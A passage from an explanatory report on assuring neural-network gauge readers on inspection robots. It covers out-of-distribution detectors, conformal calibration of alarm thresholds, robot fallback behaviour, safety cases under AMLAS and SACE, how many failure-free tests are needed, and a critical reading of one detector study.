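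Both distances miss whatever the features leave out. Training encourages a network to ignore details that do not help with its task, so a network that only locates the needle may ignore the printed numbers. Suppose a crew replaces a 0–10 bar gauge with a 0–16 bar gauge that has a similar face. At half scale the true pressure is 8 bar, but the software reports 5 bar, and the features may hardly have changed. Hodge and colleagues call this the feature gap, where a large difference in meaning has no matching difference in the features.

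### Reconstruction, disagreement and forecasts

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it only on familiar images, and the score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt image. The assumption is that the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. A powerful one may rebuild almost anything. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, met this problem when they used a large pretrained model, NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, on videos of gauges. It had been trained for reconstruction and did it so well that little error remained to signal a fault. The error also gives every pixel equal weight. A needle may cover 1% of the image, so a missing needle can add less to the score than a freshly painted wall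 behind the gauge.

A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a set of bell curves, with a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each number in the code. Training pulls these towards a standard curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent divergence measures how far a new image's curves depart from the standard:

s(x) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

Hodge and colleagues describe a detector that applies this score to motion in video. It relies on unfamiliar images having unusual codes. An image with almost no content, such as uniform fog, may go undetected, because the encoder can output the standard curves when there is nothing to encode, which brings the score close to zero.

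An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. The score is the variance of their M readings y₁ to yₘ around the mean ȳ:

s(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Ensembles are the most promising family of methods for detecting poorly learned inputs, because networks trained from different starting points often disagree where training data is sparse. If five networks reading the same gauge report 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 6.0 bar, the variance is 0.004. If they report 8.1, 6.0, 4.9, 7.2 and 6.3 bar, it is 1.18, and the average should not be trusted. The method depends on the networks making different mistakes, but five networks trained on the same summer photographs may all mistake the same line of winter glare for the needle. Hodge and colleagues judge ensembles adequate for testing models and for systems with low SILs, but not for most safety-critical use in operation.

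The last family uses time. A world model is a network that forecasts what the robot's sensors will record next. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one only on successful runs of a two-armed robot. The score compares the code of the next frame, z, with the forecast, ẑ:

s(xₜ₊₁) = ‖zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁‖²

The method assumes that normal scenes are predictable and abnormal ones are not. In a simulated test, a version that scores the model's own uncertainty responded to a change in an object's colour and to a change in its friction, which is hard to detect in a single picture. A persistent fault such as a dirty lens is harder to catch, because it looks much the same from one frame to the next and a model could forecast it accurately.

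### Checking the picture itself

Engineers can also check whether a photograph is good enough to read. A few lines of ordinary code can measure how much of the dial is overexposed or how sharp its edges are. A tester can verify a requirement such as "no more than 2% of the dial may be overexposed", but not a requirement that the photograph be familiar. This partly answers the objection that learned perception has no specification.

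Lee, Schätzle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have developed a more ambitious check for agricultural machines. *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality* (2024) introduced it, and *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025) extended it to unfamiliar images. Their model estimates how well the perception system can work with a given image and classes automated operation as unsafe if the estimate falls below a minimum. On 1,592 images, some clear and others dirty, foggy, overexposed or covered in raindrops, its accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 98.9%, equivalent to misjudging about 18 to 38 images in a set of that size.

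Dirt, fog and raindrops are also common in industrial plants, so the approach should transfer, though reading a gauge requires finer image detail than detecting an obstacle in a field. In *ICRA 2025*, an interview from TUM's robotics institute, MIRMI, the researchers mention the difficulty of producing realistic bad images and of modelling how image quality affects the network. Engineers adapting the approach to a plant would face both problems again with the plant's own cameras. A quality check will also pass a sharp, well-lit photograph of a gauge even if the network was never trained on that kind of gauge.

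Each method misses something different, so it is sensible to run several, although this produces more false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of familiar photographs will together flag up to 3%. How well any of them works on real inspections and whether they fit on the robot's computer are separate questions.

### Setting the threshold

Checking inputs with a score requires a threshold above which the score is too high. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from familiar examples alone, so engineers do not need examples of failures.

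They begin with n familiar, correctly handled photographs that played no part in training, and compute their scores. Suppose that a new photograph is also familiar, and that all n + 1 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, ignoring ties. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so the probability of a false alarm is

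(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

For this to be at most α, the chosen false alarm rate, k must be at least (1 − α)(n + 1). The threshold is therefore the kth smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. The derivation does not depend on how the detector works. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give the same rule for putting error margins around predictions in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*.

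Here are twenty invented scores, in order:

1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.7, 4.1, 5.2

For a false alarm rate of 10%, k is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. The 19th score is 4.1, so the robot flags anything above 4.1. The actual rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 20th score, 5.2. For 1%, k is 21, but there are only 20 scores, so the engineers would need at least 99 photographs.

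The rounding and the extra 1 matter in small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and treats its false alarm rate as approximate. With these twenty scores, omitting it would put the threshold at the 18th score, 3.7, and raise the rate to 3/21, or 14%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. A site has only one set, and its false alarm rate may be higher than the target. With twenty photographs and a target of 10%, about 7% of sites would have an actual false alarm rate above 20%. With 1,000 photographs, nearly all sites would be between 8% and 12%.

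Engineers must also decide whether to count false alarms per photograph or per round. At a false alarm rate of 9.5% per photograph, a round of 120 points produces about 11 false alarms. Ward and colleagues instead calibrate on whole runs, using the highest score from each. Applied to inspection rounds, a 10% rate would mean a false alarm in one round out of ten. However, the threshold is higher, so the detector misses more of the inputs it should flag, and collecting twenty calibration scores takes twenty complete rounds.

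Conformal calibration does not limit the rate of missed detections. A detector that scored photographs at random would still satisfy the guarantee, but it would flag only 9.5% of the dangerous photographs, the same share as of the harmless ones.

### When the plant changes

Exchangeability means that a photograph taken next January could just as well have been one of the calibration photographs from September, which is rarely true for long in a plant. Ward and colleagues say the guarantee does not strictly hold in use because of changing surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise limits its false alarm guarantee to conditions without distribution shift.

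Suppose dust on the lens adds 1.0 to every score but does not affect the readings. Five of the twenty photographs above would then exceed 4.1, raising the false alarm rate from 10% to about 25%. Downward drift is more dangerous. If a film of grease smooths the image and lowers the scores, the robot raises fewer alarms and appears to be doing well, while more bad photographs pass.

Barber and colleagues worked out how much a guarantee of this kind can lose. For independent photographs, the false alarm rate is at most

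α + [2 / (n + 1)] Σᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the conditions of calibration photograph i and today's conditions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. If it is 0.05 for all twenty photographs, a rate of 10% can rise to almost 20%. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) derives a similar bound for a related method. The bounds show that a little drift does limited harm, but nobody at a plant can measure these distances directly.

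Giving recent photographs more weight is a partial remedy. If the weight falls by 1% a day, a photograph from 100 days ago counts about a third as much as one from today. Barber and colleagues found that, on Australian electricity data, the standard method fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two other methods. Robust conformal prediction assumes that the shift stays within a stated limit, while adaptive conformal prediction allows any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

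Any regular recalibration can hide gradual deterioration. If the lens gets greasier each week and the software keeps adding its latest photographs to the calibration set, greasy photographs will eventually count as normal. Somebody has to confirm that each added photograph was readable and was read correctly. The original threshold is also worth keeping, because a jump in the share of photographs it flags from 10% to 25% is a sign that the robot or the plant has changed.

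### What the robot does after a flag

Flagging an input is only useful if the robot can do something better than use the reading. Ho and colleagues built a simple set of responses for a Boston Dynamics Spot that inspects gauges. They trained one world model on good views and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden dial, and gave each its own threshold. If a view falls outside the first model's threshold but within the second's, the robot records a known failure and revisits the gauge after surveying the others. If the view falls outside both because the gauge is distant and blurred, the robot zooms in and tries again. They tried this on gauges in an office.

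Taking another photograph is the easiest response, and moving a step to the side often removes a reflection. But repeated attempts weaken the check. Suppose the detector catches 90% of bad photographs and the robot tries up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a bad photograph passes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Engineers should therefore limit the number of attempts and require two accepted photographs to agree.

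Revisiting later helps when the cause of a bad image is temporary. The sun moves 15 degrees an hour, so glare at ten o'clock may be gone by noon. A two-hour delay is harmless for a pressure that rises over several days, but not for a gas leak.

Calling a person is the most reliable response and the most expensive. At a false alarm rate of 10%, ANYbotics' 120,000 monthly inspections would produce 12,000 unnecessary calls. A low threshold makes sense for a second photograph, which takes seconds, and a higher one for a call. Opinions differ on which error to avoid first, even within one paper. Ho and colleagues defend their threshold by arguing that avoiding false alarms matters more for safe deployment, but later write that false alarms are preferable to misses in safety-critical work.

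The person who takes the call should also treat the flag as a possible finding. Steam, smoke and frost on a pipe are unfamiliar to a network trained on normal days, and all can be signs of a leak. If the software just discards the photograph and marks the gauge "not read", it may throw away evidence of a leak.

Stopping is the standard response when the robot's perception of its path is in doubt, and it is usually right on a flat, open floor. In a hazardous zone, however, stopping can create new risks. A robot that stops in a narrow walkway may block an escape route, and a legged robot on stairs cannot simply cut its power. An ANYmal X that waits too long may run out of battery power or nitrogen and be stranded in the zone. Someone then has to retrieve it, perhaps during the gas release that made the scene unfamiliar.

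The site should therefore decide in advance where the robot may wait. During commissioning, engineers can mark places along the route that are level, clear of escape routes and easy for people to reach. When the robot flags its camera view of the path, it slows down and goes to the nearest marked place if it can get there without that camera. A laser scanner and a stored map may be enough. If they are not, the robot has to stop where it is, and the operators need to know at once, while it still has enough battery power for them to move it by remote control.

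## The case for building evidence over the model's whole life

A marked waiting place is useful only if the robot can reach it without using the camera whose view it flagged. A pressure trip protects a vessel only while its transmitter works, and an OOD detector helps only if high scores tend to coincide with wrong readings. People who hold the third view accept fences, trips and detectors, but argue that installing one does not show that the site is safe. They say somebody has to state what each measure must achieve, collect evidence that it does, and keep collecting it for as long as the robot is in service.

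Supporters of whole-life evidence can also point to causes of wrong readings that the other two approaches do not address. Some arise before the robot leaves the workshop. For example, the requirements may not say that the dial must be readable in winter sun, or engineers may take their test photographs on the same afternoon as their training photographs. Others appear after years of service, as crews replace gauges and the software is updated. A detector may catch some of the resulting errors, but engineers will not find the cause from its flags alone.

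### Safety cases

Engineers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites its use in aerospace, railways, defence and nuclear power. The argument starts with a top-level claim, such as "the daily round catches dangerous pressure rises often enough", which engineers split into smaller claims until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each one directly. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which lines connect claims to their evidence and assumptions.

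Writing down the assumptions is probably the most useful part. The claim about the daily round depends on pressure rising over several days. If a reviewer finds that a blocked outlet can raise it in twenty minutes, that branch of the argument fails, no matter how well the network reads dials.

Standards bodies have taken up the idea for autonomous machines. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) notes that the American standard UL 4600 requires an assurance case (the broader term) for an autonomous product's whole life cycle. DNV, a Norwegian certification company that works widely in oil and gas, recommends a similar argument for systems that contain AI.

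*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists complaints that safety cases come with little guidance on arguing well, encourage confirmation bias and handle uncertainty poorly. Confirmation bias is the most worrying of these for inspection robots, because the vendor usually knows the network best and also wants the case to succeed. A reviewer assigned to look for photographs that disprove the argument guards against this bias better than a longer document does.

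### The York methods, AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York have written two detailed methods for building safety cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the learned component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system in its surroundings.

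AMLAS has six stages. Engineers identify which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component, then turn these into measurable requirements for the model. They specify and collect the data, train a model, have people independent of the developers verify it, and integrate it into the machine. At each stage they fill in a ready-made argument pattern, and if a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

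Translating safety requirements into requirements for the model takes particular care. In a road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues begin with a safety requirement that the car must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. They turn this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed, false and misplaced detections. This average can stay high while the model does badly on the most dangerous cases, so the engineers also have to show that a model with the minimum score meets the original requirements.

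SACE has eight stages, beginning with a description of where and how the system will work, much like an ODD. The hard part is choosing how much detail to include. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a translucent door, which a laser scanner may not detect, so "door" is too coarse a description. "Floor" would be too coarse for a gas plant with open grating and removable panels. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

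Engineers then look for hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. For example, the robot photographs a dial on its morning round, low sun puts glare on the glass, and the software records the pressure as normal. In another stage, which covers operation outside the stated domain, engineers must show that the system recognises the domain's boundary and has a low-risk way to behave beyond it. Evidence for the fallback actions belongs in this stage.

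Both methods give the least guidance on the years of service, which is an awkward gap for a view that stresses the model's whole life. The SACE guidance excludes safety work done after deployment. The AMLAS argument includes a claim that the component stays safe in operation, but the 2021 guidance leaves most of the supporting evidence to other documents.

### One branch for a gauge reader

In the earlier example, a vessel normally runs at 6 bar, and about once a year a sticking control valve slowly raises the pressure. Suppose the plant relied on a worker's daily round to catch nine in ten of these rises, and a robot now takes over the round. The robot and the people who act on its findings together may miss no more than one rise in ten.

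The engineers divide this allowance among the possible causes. They might assign 5% to times when the robot is out of service and 4% to staff who do not act soon enough, which leaves 1% for misreadings. Visiting several times a day gives the software more chances to read correctly, but the same glare may cause a misreading every time, so a cautious engineer does not assume that the extra visits reduce the risk.

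Next they need a measurable requirement. If the software raises a work order at 7 bar and never reads more than 0.5 bar too low, the order will go out by the time the true pressure is 7.5 bar. On a dial that covers 10 bar in 270 degrees, 0.5 bar is 13.5 degrees of needle movement. The table uses invented figures to show how this requirement carries through AMLAS.

| AMLAS stage | What engineers must show | Possible evidence |
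|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Misreading accounts for at most 1 missed rise in 100 | Plant hazard analysis and the division of the allowance |
| 2. Requirements | At 7.5 bar and above, at most 1 photograph in 100 reads over 0.5 bar low, including in glare, at night and with dirt on the glass | Review by process engineers, simulated pressure rises |
| 3. Data | Photographs cover the whole scale in all these conditions | Counts for each combination, checks on labels |
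| 4. Learning | The chosen model suits the task | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The requirement holds on photographs new to the developers | 299 independent photographs without a failure |
| 6. Deployment | The reader works on the robot and the assumptions still hold | Trial beside the worker's rounds, comparison with transmitters, OOD flags, error log |

Errors in the other direction need their own limit. Reporting a normal 6 bar as 7 does no direct harm, but staff would learn to ignore the work orders after enough of these false alarms. At one photograph a day, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow about one false alarm per gauge every three years.

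Data is likely to cause the most trouble. Hawkins and colleagues' AMLAS guidance describes a model for detecting kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men. The plant's equivalent is an archive in which nearly every photo shows the needle at 6. Engineers can correct this by fitting the same type of gauge to a hand pump, setting the pressure themselves and having the robot photograph it around the site, with a reference instrument supplying the correct reading. Better labels can also reduce errors. In a study of eye disease that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

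### From three research hubs to six regulators

*An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) summarised what British researchers had learned from nuclear, offshore and space robots between 2017 and 2021. The paper is now dated, but some of its conclusions still hold. No single technique was enough, because mathematical proofs about neural networks needed too much computation, test coverage was hard to connect to any safety property, and statistical sampling could miss rare cases. Laboratory tests differed from real sites in light, weather and layout, and nobody could repeat a field test exactly.

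Fisher and colleagues recommended choosing a suitable technique for each component and, where possible, using several on the same component. In an earlier project on a robot that hands objects to people, simulation showed that the gripper sometimes dropped the object, and user trials showed that a sensor sometimes missed things. The researchers used both findings to improve their mathematical model. Fisher and colleagues did not cover robots that handle equipment, and they saw the use of neural network test results in a safety argument as an open problem.

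The AMLAS guidance offers a structure for that argument. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mathematical proof still could not handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

Regulators' expectations have become clearer. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, met researchers in Manchester to discuss inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted a safety case to include, among other things, simulation and physical tests, explicit assumptions, evidence for fallback modes, and a demonstration that operators can intervene. They also wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety systems are independent, so the third view includes the first as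 one item of evidence.

The case studies covered rail, nuclear, underwater and drone inspection, but not a gas plant. Participants discussing the nuclear robot warned that errors in AI and mapping could lead to missed inspections. The same concern applies equally to a robot that skips or misreads a gauge. They wanted evidence in proportion to the claims, but Abeywickrama and colleagues give no figures, such as how many photographs HSE would accept.

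### OOD detection before and after deployment

Hodge and colleagues describe uses for an OOD detector throughout the life cycle, although engineers usually think of it as something that runs while the robot works. Before training, engineers can use it to score every photograph in the archive and look at the most unusual ones. Some will be useless, such as those with a glove over the lens, and should be deleted. Others will show steam or frost, and deleting those would make the network worse, so a person has to decide which to remove.

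After the robot has spent a few weeks on site, engineers can use the same scores to compare its new photographs with the training set and find which gauges, hours or weather conditions look least familiar. This takes little work because nobody has to label the photographs first. The comparison will not reveal differences that the detector's features don't capture, such as a changed scale on an otherwise identical dial.

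Hodge and colleagues also suggest OOD detection as an acceptance criterion for software. If a detector flags 1% of photographs at the original site, the engineers might refuse to start at a new site where it flags more than 2%. The detector needs an acceptance test too, because otherwise the safety case would assume that it works. The test could require the detector to flag at least nine in ten photographs on which the reader is more than 0.5 bar low.

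Once the robot is in service, a rising share of flags can trigger a review and perhaps retraining. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and fix the problem. Retraining should not be automatic, because some problems are better solved in other ways, such as cleaning a greasy lens.

### Can generated images fill the gaps?

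Computer-generated images of rare conditions cost less than photographs. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications*, Saraiva, Souza and colleagues (2025) tried using such images to train pressure gauge detectors for offshore platforms. To about 2,500 real images, they added images rendered from 3D models with random backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, and frames that an AI video model generated from short real clips. They trained the same type of detector on four mixtures of these images and tested each detector on held-back real images.

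| Real images | Generated images | Mean average precision | Recall (share of gauges found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.936 | 0.969 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.962 | 0.972 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.868 | 0.933 |

Adding an equal number of generated images raised the precision score, but the detector found only about three more gauges in every thousand. Adding three times as many made both scores worse than using real images alone. Saraiva and colleagues write that this mixture still beat the real images, but their results show the opposite. Replacing half of the real images with generated ones gave the worst result. On this evidence, generated images can supplement a good set of photographs but not replace it.

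The experiment also did not test reading the needle, which is the task that matters here. Its detector only locates gauges. Reading might benefit more from rendered images, because the program that draws the dial also sets the needle, so the label is exact and 9 bar is as easy to produce as 6. Saraiva and colleagues rendered 1,000 images in about 13 minutes.

Generated images are well worth trying for training, but they are much weaker as test evidence, since a network may cope with rendered glare and fail on real glare. The AMLAS guidance requires engineers to show that a simulator represents the actual environment, which could take longer than photographing a real gauge on a hand pump.

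### How many tests are enough

Suppose that the network misreads a fraction p of high-pressure photographs, and that each photograph is an independent trial. The chance of reading n of them in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The longer the run, the less likely it is to be clean, and the chance falls faster when the failure rate is higher. Engineers who want 95% confidence continue until the chance of a clean run at failure rate p has fallen to 5%:

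(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 1 in 100, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the engineers need 299 photographs. For 1 in 1,000 they need 2,995. The number needed is approximately 3/p.

A single failure in the 299 photographs fails the test. The engineers could then extend the test, but only if they planned for this in advance, and allowing one failure raises the total to 473 photographs. The network also has to be much better than claimed to pass reliably. A network that misreads 1 photograph in 1,000 still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299.

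IEC 61508 has one set of SIL bands for functions in frequent or continuous use and a second set for functions that the plant needs no more than about once a year. For the second set, the last column gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the upper limit of its band.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use | Probability of failure when needed, rare use | Failure-free trials |
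|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Passing 299 tests is not enough to make a gauge reader a SIL 2 device, because the standard also sets requirements for design and development. The SIL also applies to the complete function, including the robot, the network connection and whoever receives the work order.

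The number of images needed grows quickly if engineers want the same confidence in every combination of conditions. Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example has six conditions, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. These combine in 1,728 ways, and 299 images for each would come to 516,672. A more practical approach is to find the point at which the model no longer meets its requirement. In the same example, the engineers thicken the fog until that happens, then argue that the fog in normal operation never gets that thick.

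### Repeated visits to the same gauge

The calculation assumes independent trials, and a robot on a fixed route and schedule does not provide them. If it reads a dial correctly on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday, so the second success adds little information.

Suppose a site has 100 gauges and the software always misreads five of them when the pressure is high, because of a reflection or an unusual needle. Its failure rate at high pressure is 5%. Engineers choose ten gauges at random, raise the pressure on each and photograph it 30 times, which gives 300 photographs. The chance that they choose none of the five bad gauges, and so see no failures, is 58%. If they instead chose a gauge at random for each of the 300 photographs, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in five million.

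So engineers should count gauges, and perhaps gauges in different weather, instead of photographs. A site with 120 inspection points may not have 299 gauges to test. Engineers can photograph each gauge from different angles, in different light and with different amounts of dirt, but photographs of the same dial will always have something in common.

### New sites and new versions

A second site may have another make of gauge, a different coating on the pipes or a flare on the other side of the route. Suppose the network misread 1% of photographs at the first site. If one photograph in 20 at the second site shows a new type of gauge, and the network misreads all of those and still 1% of the rest, the failure rate rises to almost 6%. The evidence from the first site still helps with the familiar gauges. Engineers have to list and test the differences between the sites, but they can only test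 the ones they notice.

Updating the model raises a similar problem at the same site, because a version retrained on new gauges may start to misread the old ones. Strictly, the 299 successes are evidence only for the earlier version. Hawkins and colleagues' AMLAS guidance requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

Rerunning the old verification photographs is an obvious check, but it gets weaker with use. Suppose developers try 20 candidate models, each of which misreads 1% of photographs, and keep any that passes the 299-photograph test. Each model has about a 5% chance of passing, so if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is one reason AMLAS keeps verification data away from the developers. A vendor that updates often will need a steady supply of new test photographs.

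### Staged deployment and operating data

Defenders of this view reply that a site need not collect all the evidence before the robot starts work. The AMLAS guidance describes an eye-disease system that spends six months advising hospital doctors, who can overrule it. A site can begin in a similar way, with a worker still walking the round and nobody relying on the robot's readings. Later it can rely on the robot for vessels that also have a pressure transmitter, and only after that for vessels where the dial is the only instrument. This keeps the potential harm from a misreading in proportion to what the site already knows about the software.

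Pooling operating data from many vessels also lets a vendor observe rare events more often. If a pressure rise happens once a year on each vessel, a vendor with data from 1,000 vessels could observe 299 rises in under four months. It would need to know the true pressures, which transmitters can supply for some vessels, and its customers would have to share the data. The volume seems achievable, given ANYbotics' 120,000 inspections a month, although most of those will show equipment in its normal state.

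Engineers can also solve part of the update problem by running the new version in the background while the robot keeps using the old one, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails or where the two disagree. If the old version's failure rate is at most 1% and the two disagree on 0.5% of photographs, the new version's rate is at most 1.5%. Counting disagreements requires no labels. A month of 120,000 inspections would produce 600 disagreements, which a person could check in five hours at 30 seconds each. The comparison must include enough high readings, however, because agreement at 6 bar is weak evidence of agreement at 8 bar.

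Another reply is that the trial calculation treats the network as a black box and ignores the rest of the safety case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists conformance to standards, a record of use, field testing, simulation and formal proof among the usual supports for conventional systems. A reviewer may reasonably accept fewer trials if the training data demonstrably covers the whole scale. But the reviewer has to judge how many fewer, and confirmation bias can do the most damage in that judgement.

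These replies work reasonably well for a gauge reader with an allowance of 1 in 100, but not for a network that must meet SIL 2 in continuous use, such as one that alone decides when to stop for a person. If the failure rate is constant, the same 95% rule requires three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years. A fleet of 100 robots running around the clock would need almost three and a half years, with no change to the software during that time.

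## Whether detectors catch the errors that matter

Most of the evidence comes from small experiments, because no site can run a fleet for years before deciding whether to trust a detector. The gauge study by Ho and colleagues at Stanford University and the robotics company Field AI is the closest to a real inspection round. They report that their detector classified more than 90% of test videos correctly. A plant needs to know how many wrong readings the detector would have stopped, which is harder to work out from their results.

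### Two forecasting models and a decision rule

Ho and colleagues filmed gauges in an office and at an industrial site between 9 July and 8 August 2025. A person operated the equipment remotely, and the robot stood still while the camera moved. The videos last about ten seconds each and fall into three classes. In a success, the camera centres the gauge well enough for an accurate reading. In a known failure, the gauge is out of the frame, partly hidden or at too steep an angle, and the robot produces a wrong reading. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) video, shadow, glare or blur prevents the robot from producing any reading.

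The detector has two world models, one for successes and one for known failures. Each learned from 14 videos to forecast the next frame. Each model scores a new video by its highest-scoring pair of frames and flags the video if that score exceeds a threshold. The thresholds come from conformal calibration on 45 success videos for the first model and 37 failure videos for the second. The video's label depends on both models.

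| Success model | Failure model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Flags | Success |
| Flags | Accepts | Known failure |
| Flags | Flags | OOD |
| Accepts | Accepts | None defined |

The test set had 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 OOD videos. Ho and colleagues give a total of 290 videos, but the listed training, validation, calibration and test videos add up to 257. The missing 33 do not change the test percentages, but they make the study harder to check.

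### Seven scores at three thresholds

The best usable score was the latent prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual codes of the next frame. At the 90% threshold, chosen to target 10% false alarms, it correctly labelled 48 of 53 OOD videos, 34 of 37 known failures and 41 of 45 successes. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct labels for OOD videos, known failures and successes, in that order.

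| Score | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction error | 91 / 92 / 91 | 77 / 89 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 9 |
| Training loss | 85 / 89 / 80 | 55 / 76 / 51 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| Distance from the average code | 55 / 81 / 40 | 38 / 73 / 18 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
| Variation of the code over time | 53 / 59 / 33 | 30 / 43 / 7 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 49 / 49 / 40 | 36 / 19 / 38 | 17 / 17 / 0 |
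| Angle from the average code | 40 / 68 / 42 | 36 / 51 / 29 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 / 90 / 90 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The 100% threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. At this threshold, the success model using latent prediction error flagged none of the 53 out-of-distribution videos, so an ordinary calibration video must have scored at least as high as every one of them. A single odd recording in the calibration set can therefore raise the threshold enough to disable the detector.

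Ho and colleagues write that lower thresholds catch more out-of-distribution videos but do worse on familiar ones. In their results for latent prediction error, however, both improve as the threshold falls. This happens because the decision rule counts a success as correct only if the failure model flags it, and the failure model flags fewer successes at higher thresholds. Many of the unflagged successes probably end up with no label.

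The Mahalanobis distance has the best figures in the table, but Ho and colleagues suspect that it overfits the calibration videos and would flag a good view that merely looks different. Their suspicion seems well founded. The compressed frame is a 32 by 18 grid, and even with one number per position, the covariance matrix has 166,176 distinct entries to estimate from a few dozen videos. The percentages are also odd, because no whole number of videos out of 37 or 45 gives 90% or 95%, although 18 and 19 out of 20 would.

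Ho and colleagues also compared the detector's timing with that of a human observer, this time at the 95% threshold. Latent prediction error crossed the threshold 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before the observer recognised the class, depending on the class and the model. Training loss crossed it 0.7 to 2.1 seconds after the observer recognised the class. The Mahalanobis distance crossed it up to 9 seconds before the observer did so, about a second into a ten-second video, so it was probably responding to something present from the start, such as the background.

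A lead of two or three seconds matters little for a pressure that rises over days, and it disappears when the robot sends its frames to an outside computer, as this one did. An early label can also be wrong. On OOD videos, the failure model crossed its threshold an average of 2.5 seconds before the observer, and the success model 1.8 seconds before. Under the written rule, a video flagged only by the failure model counts as a success. If those averages are typical, a robot that acted on the first label would briefly accept a view full of glare.

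### How much 135 videos can show

The detector correctly labelled 34 of 37 known failures. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 78% to 98%, so the detector may mislabel as few as one known failure in fifty or more than one in five. The interval is 79% to 97% for the out-of-distribution (OOD) videos and 79% to 98% for the successes.

These intervals assume that the videos are independent, but all were recorded at one office and one industrial site in a single month, so many probably show the same gauges in similar light. Ho and colleagues do not give separate results for the two sites. If most of the glare came from one site and most of the good views from the other, the models could have scored well partly by distinguishing the sites.

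The study also compared seven scores at three thresholds and chose the best combination using the test videos. The best of 21 results tends to look better than it would on new videos. But training the models three times gave nearly identical results, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain them.

### Bad views and wrong readings

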